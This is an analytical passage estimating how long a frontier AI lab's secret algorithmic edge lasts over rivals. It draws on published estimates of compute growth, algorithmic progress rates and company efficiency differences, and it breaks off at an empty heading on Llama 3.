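A leak at any time in the first two and a half years shortens the lead over a rival growing 1.4x a year. If the rival is growing 10.7x a year, a leak shortens the lead only if it happens within about seven weeks, because after that the rival will catch up on its own before it can finish a training run with the stolen method. Better secrecy therefore adds little to the lead over a fast-growing rival, unless the leader keeps making discoveries that the rival would otherwise copy.

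If the edge consists of several small gains, a partial leak shortens the lead proportionally. If two of the five 1.2x gains leak, the leader keeps an advantage of about 1.7x, which gives it a lead of 2.8 months over the fast-growing rival.

### When spending slows

The growth of 3.55x a year requires budgets to rise 2.35x a year. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Nesov calculated that the largest training system would then cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He thought the first figure was barely plausible, and the second probably impossible unless AI had become far more capable and commercially successful by 2030.

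If budgets stop growing, training compute will grow only as fast as price-performance, at 1.4x a year. Nesov calculates that training systems will grow about 2,000x between 2022 and 2028, and that the next 2,000x would take 22 years. Ignoring software progress, a 2.5x edge that lasts just under nine months at the current pace would last 2.7 years, because the rival would take almost four times as long to increase its compute by 2.5x.

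The commenter who estimated 3.4x a year for the near future expected a milder slowdown. He thought chip production would keep growing about 1.3x a year and chips would keep improving about 1.2x, for combined growth of 1.56x a year. At that rate the 2.5x edge lasts 2.1 years.

Leads would get this long only if software progress slowed too. If methods kept improving 3x a year while budgets stood still, the lead would be only 7.7 months, as in the table. Whitfill and colleagues give a reason to expect this slowdown. In their model, progress in methods comes from experiments, which need compute. Over time, the growth rate of software settles at a fixed fraction, λ/β, of the growth rate of experimental compute. They cite an estimate of 0.95 for this fraction at OpenAI.

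With that value, if compute grows 3.55x a year, software improves about 3.3x a year and the 2.5x edge lasts about four and a half months. If compute grows only 1.4x a year, software improves a little under 1.4x, so the rival's effective compute grows about 1.9x a year and the edge lasts about 17 months. In this model, halving the exponential growth rate of compute doubles the lead time.

Counting researchers as well as compute changes this only slightly. OpenAI's staff has been growing about 1.6x a year. If staff kept growing while compute growth halved, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that time horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. They also assume that AI won't speed up research enough to make compute unimportant. If AI did, slower spending might not slow software progress.

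Another commenter on Nesov's post expected software progress to respond much more slowly. He guessed, with low confidence, that if labs stopped adding compute and staff immediately, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its speed, partly because labs would learn to use their existing compute and people more efficiently. He therefore thought a slowdown in compute by 2029 would not become obvious in AI progress until 2031 or 2032. If he is right, a 2.5x edge would last about eight months at the start of the slowdown and about a year once algorithmic progress had fallen to half speed.

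Whitfill and colleagues also estimate how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay progress. They used OpenAI's own forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows after about 2028. Models would complete half of all one-month tasks by 2029 on the old trend, but not until 2033 with the slower growth. The delay in reaching 80% reliability on tasks of that length is seven years.

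In this world, both labs would progress more slowly, so the leader would stay ahead for longer. But its 2.5x compute multiple would still let it complete tasks only about 1.5 times as long as the rival's, and the gap might even be smaller. Whitfill and colleagues found a straight-line relationship between the logarithms of compute and time horizon that explained about 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points, or 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its compute. However, the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. If it keeps flattening, each multiple of compute, including the leader's 2.5x, will add less capability than before.

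### When the rival cannot keep up

So far the leader and rival have grown at the same speed, but this may not last. Dwarkesh Patel titled the opening part of his podcast interview with SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel "Two labs will soon control most of the world's compute". If the leader is one of those two labs and the rival is not, the rival's compute will grow more slowly than the leader's.

The formula needs a second growth rate in that case. Let the leader's effective compute grow by g_L a year and the rival's by g_R. The lead at the level the leader reaches after t years is

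T(t) = ln M / ln g_R + t × (ln g_L / ln g_R − 1)

The secret method contributes only the first term, which stays constant while the second grows every year. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows 10.7x a year, while the rival has a fixed budget and its effective compute grows 4.2x. With a 2.5x method, the lead starts at 7.7 months and grows by about 7.8 months a year. After two years it is almost two years long, but more than half of it comes from the leader's growing budget and would exist without the secret method.

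Secret methods can cause the same kind of drift if the leader keeps finding them and the rival never learns them. For example, suppose both labs' compute grows 3.55x a year, but the leader's methods improve 3x a year and the rival's improve 1.7x. The lead starts at about six months and grows by 3.8 months a year.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, ask whether a developer with a fixed budget ever catches up with one whose budget keeps growing. Better chips and shared methods keep both improving, but the richer one improves faster. Whether the gap closes depends on how capability is measured. If the measure has a ceiling, such as a benchmark score out of 100%, the gap eventually closes because both developers approach the same maximum. If it has no ceiling, the gap closes only if the measure rises extremely slowly with compute C, more slowly than log log C.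 Time horizon rises much faster than that, so the gap in time horizon doesn't close.

They give the example of two software engineers who use AI. One checks the code every few hours and wants each piece to be right. This engineer will eventually notice little difference between an expensive model and a cheap one, since neither can be more than 100% accurate. The other wants the model to work alone for as long as possible, and will always prefer the more expensive one. Chess already resembles the first case. Any cheap phone can beat the world champion, so the strongest chess engines have no practical advantage against human players.

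The same improvement can be large on one measure and small on another. When each step of a task has a small chance of going wrong, the length of task a model can finish, called its time horizon, is roughly inversely proportional to that chance. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the time horizon, and Fogelson and colleagues estimate that this takes about 90 times as much compute. On a benchmark of short tasks, the same improvement might raise the score from 98% to 99%, which few users would notice.

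With the growth rates above and the same 90x figure, the gap in average prediction error between two labs that start out equal would widen for about three and a half years before narrowing. The richer lab would have to keep increasing its budget by 2.5x a year throughout. If Nesov is right that spending must slow around 2029, the richer lab's extra growth would stop before the gap peaked.

Proprietary methods slow the poorer developer, and Fogelson and colleagues accept that this could weaken its main way of catching up. They argue that the two developers still converge in the long run on measures with a ceiling, as long as some progress is shared across the field. They reach the same conclusion about methods that work better at larger scale, which act like a faster-growing budget for the richer developer.

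This matters most for capabilities that are dangerous once a model is good enough, such as guiding a novice through a key step in making a weapon. A rival that grows more slowly still reaches any fixed level eventually. In the example where the leader grows 10.7x a year and the rival 4.2x, the rival reaches a capability that took the leader three years about two and a half years after the leader does, including the 7.7 months from the secret method. Fogelson and colleagues similarly conclude that export controls would delay a country's progress on such capabilities but not stop it.

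## How fast software improves across the field

A secret algorithmic advantage loses value as fast as rivals' methods improve. Published estimates of that rate of improvement range from about 1.6x to 60x a year, partly because labs rarely disclose their training compute and partly because researchers have measured different things.

### The least compute that reaches a fixed score

One way to measure how fast software improves uses only each model's release date, training compute and score on a test. The researcher picks a score, finds the first model that reached it, and looks for later models that reached it with less compute than any before them. A line fitted through these models gives the yearly rate of improvement. If the least compute needed fell from 10²⁵ FLOP one year to 10²⁴ the next, the rate is 10x a year.

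Aaron Scher used this method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and scores from Artificial Analysis, which averages ten benchmarks into one index. He fitted a separate line for every fifth point on the index, using models released between March 2023 and September 2025. On the median line, the compute needed to reach a given score fell 16x a year. An average using weights he chose himself gave 57x, which he rounds to 60x. He expected about 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

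The rate varies greatly between the separate lines. The required compute fell about 2x a year at an index score of 50 and about 30,000x a year at 45. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, and Scher doesn't think the field's algorithms improved that much in a week. The two labs differed in efficiency, and the method counted that difference as progress over time.

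Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Scher removed both and got a median of 16x and an average of 44x, and Shah withdrew the claim. He still considers the method unreliable, because its results vary so much with choices that shouldn't matter. He also thinks it overstates progress, because developers tune newer models more heavily to the benchmarks, and because reasoning models do some of their computing while answering questions, which training compute doesn't include.

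Despite this, Scher and Shah ended up with similar estimates. Shah agreed that 3x a year is too low for this kind of progress. Both then forecast how much less compute a model released one year after DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which came out in September 2025, would need to match it. Scher forecast 20x less and Shah about 13x less.

Individual pairs of models can also give very high rates of improvement. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model did better with about a tenth of the training compute, which works out to roughly 40x a year. Scher cites a finding that prices have fallen more slowly, with the cost of a given benchmark performance dropping 5x to 10x a year, and he treats this as a small reason to lower his estimate.

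### Fitting a model of compute, time and capability

The other method assumes an equation and fits it to data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on one capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI uses a rescaled version of it for the ECI. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the capability that extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the model's algorithms and data.

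Estimating k requires models that differ only in compute. Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models, with each generation trained using one recipe at four sizes, and got an average k of 0.168. Given k, they could calculate each model's b from its capability and compute. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

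This figure is very sensitive to k, which sits in the denominator of an exponent. The Llama 2 models alone give a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4x a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20x. Across the three families, the estimates range from 1x to 50x a year. Scher objects that a central estimate based on only twelve models is barely more reliable than his own. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues also tried the least-compute method, which gave estimates from 2x to 400x a year with a median of about 10x. They trust this method less than their main result.

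By the same numbers, a one-generation advantage from a 2.5x method is worth 0.168 × ln 2.5, or about 0.15 points on the capability scale. Frontier models gained about 0.55 points a year from compute and software together, so a rival that improves at that pace makes up the difference in a little over three months.

The most widely cited rate, about 3x a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Anson Ho also led. It covers 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, which later teaches the model to follow instructions and to reason. When Epoch AI updated the data, the 95% confidence interval widened to between 1.5x and 64x a year.

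Parker Whitfill objected that the 2024 estimate treats all labs as having equally good software at any one time. If the labs with the best methods also have the most compute, the estimate attributes some of the gains from their methods to compute and is too low. If the labs with the least compute have the best methods, extra compute looks less useful than it is and the estimate is too high. Ho concedes in Epoch AI's newsletter that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than his paper's. The assumption of equal software is a particular problem here because it rules out a lab with a secret advantage.

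Ho's guess of 10x a year in the same newsletter includes post-training, and he says it could change from day to day. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two designs have so much in common.

### Why catching up is faster than moving the frontier

Scher separates catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to match an old result falls. Frontier progress is the gain in the best capability at a given amount of compute that comes from better algorithms. Only catch-up progress can be measured directly, because nobody trains a huge model with outdated methods just to compare it with a new one.

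Followers have an advantage in catching up because they can distil the leading model or use it to write training data. They also know that the result is possible, and sometimes how the leader got it. On the other hand, if extra compute brings diminishing returns at the frontier, better algorithms may save more compute there than elsewhere. Scher isn't sure how strong this effect is on practical tasks.

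At the measured catch-up rate of 16x to 60x a year, a 2.5x edge lasts between 2.7 and 4 months. That rate includes gains from copying and distillation, which a secretive leader tries to prevent. If the leader keeps its best model private and its method doesn't leak, a rival has to find its own improvements and will probably progress more slowly. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate, so their 6x rate is closer to what that rival would achieve.

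### Retraining the old recipes

A third approach is to retrain old and new methods on the same hardware and compare them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to explain the 22,000x gain that the 2024 paper estimated for 2012 to 2023.

One study took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components mattered little. The older activation function raised the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, the older way of encoding word positions by 1.44, and the older optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters) by 1.67. A different learning-rate schedule changed the result by less than 5%.

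The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects of four changes made since 2017 predicts a 3.55x improvement, but Gundlach and colleagues found that a Transformer with all four was only 1.33x as efficient as one without them, or 2.7x when they compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves. They compare this to a Model T engine, which would run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. A leading lab's secret methods could overlap too, so five that each save 1.2x in separate tests might together give much less than 2.5x.

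Josephson and his team tested several changes on a GPT-2 model with 165 million parameters, about a ninth of the original's size. Three of them together gave a 3.5x gain, but one was FlashAttention, which makes chips work faster without reducing the number of operations, so it wouldn't count in Gundlach's FLOP-based measure. Another method, multi-query attention, gave no training gain at this size but became important later because it saves memory, which is scarce for large models.

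These experiments held the data fixed, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) varied it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At the largest size, the newest dataset was worth 12x over the oldest, and the newest recipe was worth 3.7x over the oldest.

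Using the newest recipe and dataset together gave 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 44x, so the gains from recipe and data seem to overlap too, at least when measured in compute. Patel and Han list several reasons why their rate is only about half the usual 3x. Their models may be too small to benefit from some methods, and they did not test synthetic data, data written by experts, or better tokenizers (the software that splits text into pieces for the model).

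### Gains that grow with scale

The small experiments do not explain most of the 22,000x gain. Gundlach and colleagues found that the components they tested gave less than 10x, and they estimated that methods in the wider literature would add less than another 10x. They attribute the rest to two of the changes saving more compute in larger training runs.

To measure the largest change, the replacement of LSTMs by Transformers, they trained models of each type at many sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to 20 million for LSTMs and 29 million for Transformers. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss, their estimate of the error that no model could remove, and fitted a curve to the remainder:

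loss − 1.9 = A × C^α

Here C is training compute and A is a constant. A more negative α means that loss falls faster as compute rises. They found an α of −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. This difference is why the Transformer's advantage grew with compute in the experiments that Epoch AI's newsletter cited.

These exponents imply that every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. The advantage from improvements to the Transformer since 2017 barely grew with compute, since the modern version and one with the newer components removed had nearly the same slope.

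The second change corrected earlier advice about how to divide extra compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised labs to spend most of it on larger models. Two years later, researchers who trained a model called Chinchilla found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much more compute a lab would need if it followed the earlier advice, without training new models for this part. The difference was small near the sizes Kaplan had tested, but it reached 3.7x at about 1.3×10²² FLOP, the compute of notable models in 2023. By their formula it would be about 7x at 10²³ FLOP.

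Extended to that 2023 level, the LSTM-to-Transformer change gives 352x and the Chinchilla correction gives 3.7x. Everything else contributes 2.6x, for a total of about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year since 2012. On a log scale, the first two account for 88% of the total. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000x estimate. The paper's suggested explanations for this gap are better data or many small innovations left out of the count.

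The main weakness is how far the estimate extrapolates. Ho notes that the LSTM experiments stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure lies about five orders of magnitude beyond them. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding fixed the result measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. They also found little earlier research on how best to scale LSTMs, so better settings could shrink the gap between the exponents. In every version they tried, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress.

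They may even have undercounted scale-dependent gains, because they gave mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, a constant 2x advantage. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which this advantage also grew with compute, though their estimates differ widely. One is 7x at 10²² FLOP and the other is 20x at 10²⁰. Ho thinks this explanation is limited, because models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains that improvement more easily.

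### Progress that the rival already has

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the measured rate does nothing to help a rival catch up. They describe a lab that trains a larger mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and never changes its method. Its algorithms appear to improve 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale, but they show no progress when compared with ordinary Transformers, over which the advantage stays at 2x.

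Both the leader and the rival already use Transformers, so the comparison with LSTMs is irrelevant to the gap between them. A rival that just buys more chips gains only the extra compute. Multiplying its compute growth by a software rate that includes the Transformer's increasing advantage over LSTMs would overstate how quickly it catches up. One way to remove this effect is to hold compute fixed. Using an earlier version of Gundlach's results, Forethought calculates that algorithmic efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. Even at this slower rate, nearly all of the progress came from the switch to Transformers.

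In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have contributed a gain of less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. He counts other progress separately, including better data, methods that let models read longer texts, and engineering that runs chips more efficiently. The engineering gains are limited because a lab can't use more than 100% of a chip's speed.

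Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 and costs about $73 to train. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train seven years earlier, or about 600x as much. He suggests that cheaper hardware could explain 6x of this, better algorithms 5x, engineering 2.5x and better data 8x. The three software factors multiply to 100x, or 1.9x a year. The split is his guess, and he says he has no experience training language models.

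He also suspects that Amodei's guess of about 4x a year counts some gains twice. Suppose a lab buys more chips, the larger cluster runs at 40% of its peak speed instead of 60%, and engineers then bring it back to 60%. Calling this a 1.5x software gain while also counting all the new chips as extra compute would overstate the lab's growth.

One commenter on the first version of the post collected published figures for how much of their chips' peak speed large training runs achieved. The figures stayed between 30% and 55% from 2019 to 2025, so engineering gains had added less than 2x, far below the 20x Byrnes had allowed for. The commenter also listed methods used by the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including an optimiser called Muon, which they thought was worth about 2x alone. Byrnes raised his estimate for learning algorithms from 3–5x to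 10x. One of Gundlach's co-authors replied that their study stops in mid-2023, before most of these methods appeared.

Another commenter disagreed with Byrnes that efficiency figures cannot capture reasoning training, because a small model with that training can match a much larger one without it. This objection matters if the lead is measured in capability. Ho's newsletter puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10x on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Byrnes allows 10x for algorithms in total, which implies a smaller gain in any one year. A commenter also defended the 2024 estimate, which covers many models of different sizes and dates. In principle, this variety makes it possible to separate better methods from extra compute statistically, but the two rose together so closely that the results are very noisy.

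### What the rates do to a 2.5x edge

The table shows how long a rival would need to make up a 2.5x disadvantage at each estimated rate of software improvement. The last column assumes that the rival's training compute also grows 3.55x a year, the rate at which the largest training systems have grown.

| Estimate | Period and data | Software rate per year | Range | Software only | Software and compute |
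|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025, small retrained models | 1.57x | 1.49–1.65x | 24 months | 6.4 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023, extrapolated experiments | 2.1x | not given as a yearly range | 15 months | 5.5 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023, pre-training | 3x | 1.5–64x | 10 months | 4.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores to late 2025 | 6x | 1–50x | 6.1 months | 3.6 months |
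| Epoch AI newsletter | Personal guess, 2026 | 10x | 2–50x | 4.8 months | 3.1 months |
| MIRI | 2023–2025, catch-up | 16–60x | 2–200x around a guess of 20x | 2.7–4 months | 2.1–2.7 months |

*The last two columns apply the lead-time formula to each central rate.*

The software rates differ greatly, but they all give a lead of about two to six and a half months over a rival that keeps adding compute. The choice of rate matters much more for a rival that cannot spend more. If its compute grows only 1.4x a year, using Patel and Han's rate lengthens the lead from 7.7 months to 14.

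### A secret that is worth more at scale

The table uses a fixed multiplier of 2.5x for the leader. If the secret method instead behaved like the Transformer, its multiplier would grow 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. A method worth 2.5x at the leader's current scale would then be worth 6.1x when the leader trains with ten times as much compute. Against a rival that improves only its software, at 3x a year, the lead would be 10 months at the current scale and 20 months at the larger one.

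For a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute, the same method would be worth only 1.02x, so a leak to that lab would barely reduce the leader's advantage. The lead therefore depends on how much compute each lab has and on the capability level used to measure it. Gundlach and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the whole field. Developers at the compute frontier may have become thousands of times more efficient, while at 10¹⁶ FLOP the gain could be only about 20x over a decade, less than the gain from hardware.

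Some methods may help less at larger scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering out poor training data helped at small scale but became harmful with enough compute. Patel and Han suspect something similar, because a large model can learn from mediocre text that would waste a small model's capacity. A secret filtering technique might therefore help a small rival that stole it more than the leader that developed it.

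Scale also affects who discovers a method. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up AI research, disputes Josephson's view that the best methods take a great deal of compute to find. He thinks researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and notes that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer labs can afford frontier runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use hundreds of H100s, which most outsiders cannot afford.

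Among labs that can afford such experiments, growth in compute may make an algorithmic secret harder to keep. Forethought imagines that nobody had invented the Transformer before 2026. Even a badly built one would then beat an LSTM by about 100x, so a researcher who tried the idea could hardly miss it. Gundlach estimates that the advantage was about 77x in 2017, and in the smallest experiments it was under 10x, where poor settings could easily have hidden it. If a leader's method has an advantage that grows with compute, the leader would gain more from it each year, but rivals of similar size would also find it easier to notice.

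## How much better one lab's methods can be

The lead-time formula assumes the leader has a 2.5x multiplier. An edge of that size over another frontier lab is plausible, because labs regularly find improvements of 1.2x to 2x and do not all find the same ones. Edges of 10x or more also occur, but mostly over labs that have fallen behind, or briefly after someone discovers a new way to train. Little evidence so far supports edges of 100x between frontier labs.

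### Adding up small discoveries

According to Amodei, compute multipliers are often about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and rarely 10x. He published no data for these sizes, but they fit the retraining experiments, in which every component that mattered had a multiplier below 2x.

He guesses that gains total about 4x a year. A lab that found only 1.2x gains would need seven or eight of them a year to reach that total. A 2.5x lead over a rival would take five such gains, or about eight months of discoveries that the rival neither makes nor copies. One 2x discovery and one 1.2x discovery would give nearly the same lead.

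The rival makes discoveries too, so the leader's edge is the difference between what the two labs have found. If the leader has eight gains of 1.2x that the rival lacks, and the rival has three that the leader lacks, the edge is 1.2⁵, or about 2.5x. Two labs that read the same papers and hire from the same pool of researchers will find many of the same things, which keeps the difference small. Gundlach and colleagues also found overlap between methods, which shrinks the difference further.

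A single method can also give as large a gain as a hardware generation. The Chinchilla correction gave a gain of about 3.7x at the scale of notable models in 2023. Had its discoverers kept it secret instead of publishing it, they would have had a one-generation advantage over any rival still following the older advice. Discoveries of 10x or more are much rarer. Josephson estimates the Transformer's gain at 10x to 50x at large scale, and nearly all the scale-dependent advances his team could find were the Transformer or methods derived from it.

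### Comparing developers at equal compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much developers differ. They collected 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, mostly open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For each one they had a training compute estimate and a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

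ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + period + company + residual

Here y is the model's score, adjusted for lucky guesses, and C is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, so the equation can't predict scores above 100%. The period term is the same for all models from the same nine to twelve months, so it captures progress that the whole field shares. The company term is the same for all of a developer's models, and the residual is what the other terms leave unexplained for each model.

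They estimated β at 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2. Any other term can then become a compute multiplier:

M = 10^(effect / β)

The period effect between the start and the end of the data was 0.69 in log-odds, which corresponds to 7.5x for shared progress. By the same conversion, a 2.5x edge adds 0.31, enough to raise a score of 50% to about 58%.

Mertens and colleagues also divided up the variation in scores with a Shapley decomposition, which averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added to the equation. Compute explained 32% of the variation across all 809 models, and 45% when they kept only ten major developers. Company effects explained between 14% and 34%, depending on which models they included. Shared progress explained only 3–10%, partly because it raises the scores of all models from the same period, so it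 does little to separate them. In the full sample, 47% of the variation was unexplained.

### The 61x and 41x gaps

The largest company effects, for Microsoft and Nvidia, imply that these companies used compute about 61 times as efficiently as the comparison group of small developers, many of them non-profits. The figure is therefore a gap between large companies and small developers, mostly on smaller models, rather than between two frontier labs.

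The coefficients Mertens and colleagues published can also be used to compare the large labs, though their paper doesn't do this. The table shows how much more efficient OpenAI was than four other developers, according to their equation.

| OpenAI's edge over | All 809 models | Larger half of the major developers' models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.2x | 1.8x |
| Google | 1.7x | 4.0x |
| DeepSeek | 4.6x | 4.2x |
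| Meta | 2.2x | 31x |

*This reference's own arithmetic, from the coefficients in Mertens and colleagues.*

Most of these gaps are between 1x and 5x, so a one-generation advantage would fit among them. But the estimates are very imprecise. The standard error on OpenAI's effect in the full sample corresponds to a factor of about 7.5. Labs with similar amounts of compute probably share much of that error, so comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than this suggests, but the data still cannot distinguish a 2x edge from no edge. Meta's gap changes from 2.2x to 31x depending on the choice of models. xAI comes out ahead of OpenAI in both columns, although Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

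Errors in the compute figures distort the estimated company effects. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For DeepSeek-V3 they get about 6×10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 16 times Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. This is probably because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. If the formula counts all of them, it overstates the compute used and makes a compute-saving method look inefficient, so DeepSeek's low efficiency score may be an artefact.

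After controlling for compute, period and company, a model at the 90th percentile among the major developers turned compute into test scores 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a single firm can train two models whose efficiency differs by more than 40x. They suggest experiments, specialisation and fine-tuning as causes, and errors in the compute estimates must add to the spread.

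Temporary secrets probably account for some of this spread. The equation gives each company a single effect for the whole two and a half years, so if a lab had a 2.5x edge for six months before its rivals caught up, most of that edge would show up in the residuals of a few models. A small company effect therefore doesn't rule out the kind of short lead that a one-generation advantage would give.

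### Why compute still dominates at the frontier

The best model in the first period of the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and the best in the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues divided the improvement, about 2.5 in log-odds, into four parts. Compute contributed +2.9, which alone exceeds the whole improvement. Shared progress contributed +0.7 and the difference between the two companies +0.3. Model-specific factors contributed −1.3, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 was by Meta's.

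The +0.3 is OpenAI's 2.2x advantage over Meta, about the size of a hardware generation. It looks small only because compute grew 5,000-fold over the same period. By the same accounting, compute explained 77% of Llama 2's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's, the source of the study's headline figure of 80–90%.

The 5,000x figure is doubtful because it relies on an outside estimate of about 4×10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, some 13 times Nesov's. If Nesov is right, compute grew a little under 400x and contributed about +2.0, still twice as much as shared progress and the company difference combined. Compute remained the largest contributor when Mertens and colleagues removed all estimates from the source of the GPT-4.5 figure.

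A 2.5x edge still matters between two labs that own the same chips. Compute dominates the comparison between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5 because their compute differed enormously, but between labs with equal compute, methods and data account for the entire gap. The dominance of compute matters more for a leader whose rival has a bigger budget, since a rival with ten times the compute would more than cancel a 2.5x advantage in methods.

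Methods mattered much more among small models. In early 2023, the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15% was Google's Flan UL2, which was trained with about 10²³ FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored slightly higher with one-fiftieth of the compute. Shared progress and company effects contributed about equally to this reduction.

The data also leave out reasoning models, the best-known private discovery of the period. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of them, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no figures for the compute these models use while answering. With the ten models included, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, although compute was still the largest factor.

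### What a company effect can contain

A company effect covers everything that makes a developer's models better for their compute, and secret algorithms may be a minor part of it. Distillation is another likely contributor. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, an older language model, with 3% of its training compute. If we counted only DistilBERT's compute, we would credit its developer with a gain of more than 30x. The same essay cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of what synthetic data (text that a model writes for training) can do, which may help explain why Microsoft ranks so high.

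Unlike distillation, better data can give a lab an edge at the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, according to the same essay, including reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks where a model learns by trial and error. A few leading American labs buy new environments at very high prices, and the labs that follow them, often Chinese, buy the same ones later at a steep discount, according to the newsletter Interconnects. This edge would shrink as the data got cheaper, even without a leak.

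Developers can also tune their models to a test. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the gap between efficient and inefficient models was 186x instead of 41x. They suspect that some developers had tuned their models for mathematics. A 10x advantage on one benchmark may therefore be much smaller on ordinary tasks.

Tuning models for benchmarks can also hide a leader's edge. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* argues that big closed labs have more varied data, get more feedback from business customers, and care less about benchmark scores. If so, the gap on real tasks is probably larger than the gap on benchmarks.

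Fogelson and colleagues also include gains specific to one firm's combination of models, hardware and agentic scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. A method tuned to one lab's chips and code may give a 2x gain there and much less elsewhere. Such a method helps the leader as much as a secret algorithm would, and a rival who learned it would not get the full benefit.

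### The forecast of 10x to 100x

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted much larger private advantages in Situational Awareness. He wrote that unless their secrets leaked, a few American labs would be "way ahead" within a couple of years, with an algorithmic advantage worth 10x, 100x or more in compute. He thought this advantage would be far larger than the difference between 7nm and 3nm chips, which are made with an older and a newer manufacturing process.

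He estimated that compute efficiency was improving by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2x, with further gains from post-training and better use of models. Until about 2022, labs published most of their methods, including mixture-of-experts models and the Chinchilla result, and he thought this was why open models were still fairly good in 2024. He said the leading labs had since stopped publishing and academic researchers were contributing little to the frontier. If the labs kept progressing at the old rate in secret, outsiders would fall behind by a growing multiple.

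A lab whose methods improve 3.2x a year takes two years to build a 10x advantage and four to build 100x if its rivals' methods don't improve. If the rivals' methods improve 1.8x a year, the advantage grows by only about 1.8x a year, and reaching 10x takes four years. The forecast therefore depends as much on the rivals' own discoveries as on the leader's secrecy.

Aschenbrenner also expected a discontinuity. He thought labs would soon run out of useful text to train on, and that the solution, probably some mix of reinforcement learning and synthetic data, would be as important as the original idea of a large language model. A lab without it would be stuck even with far more compute, so a fixed compute multiplier can't describe this advantage.

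### The argument from Llama 3

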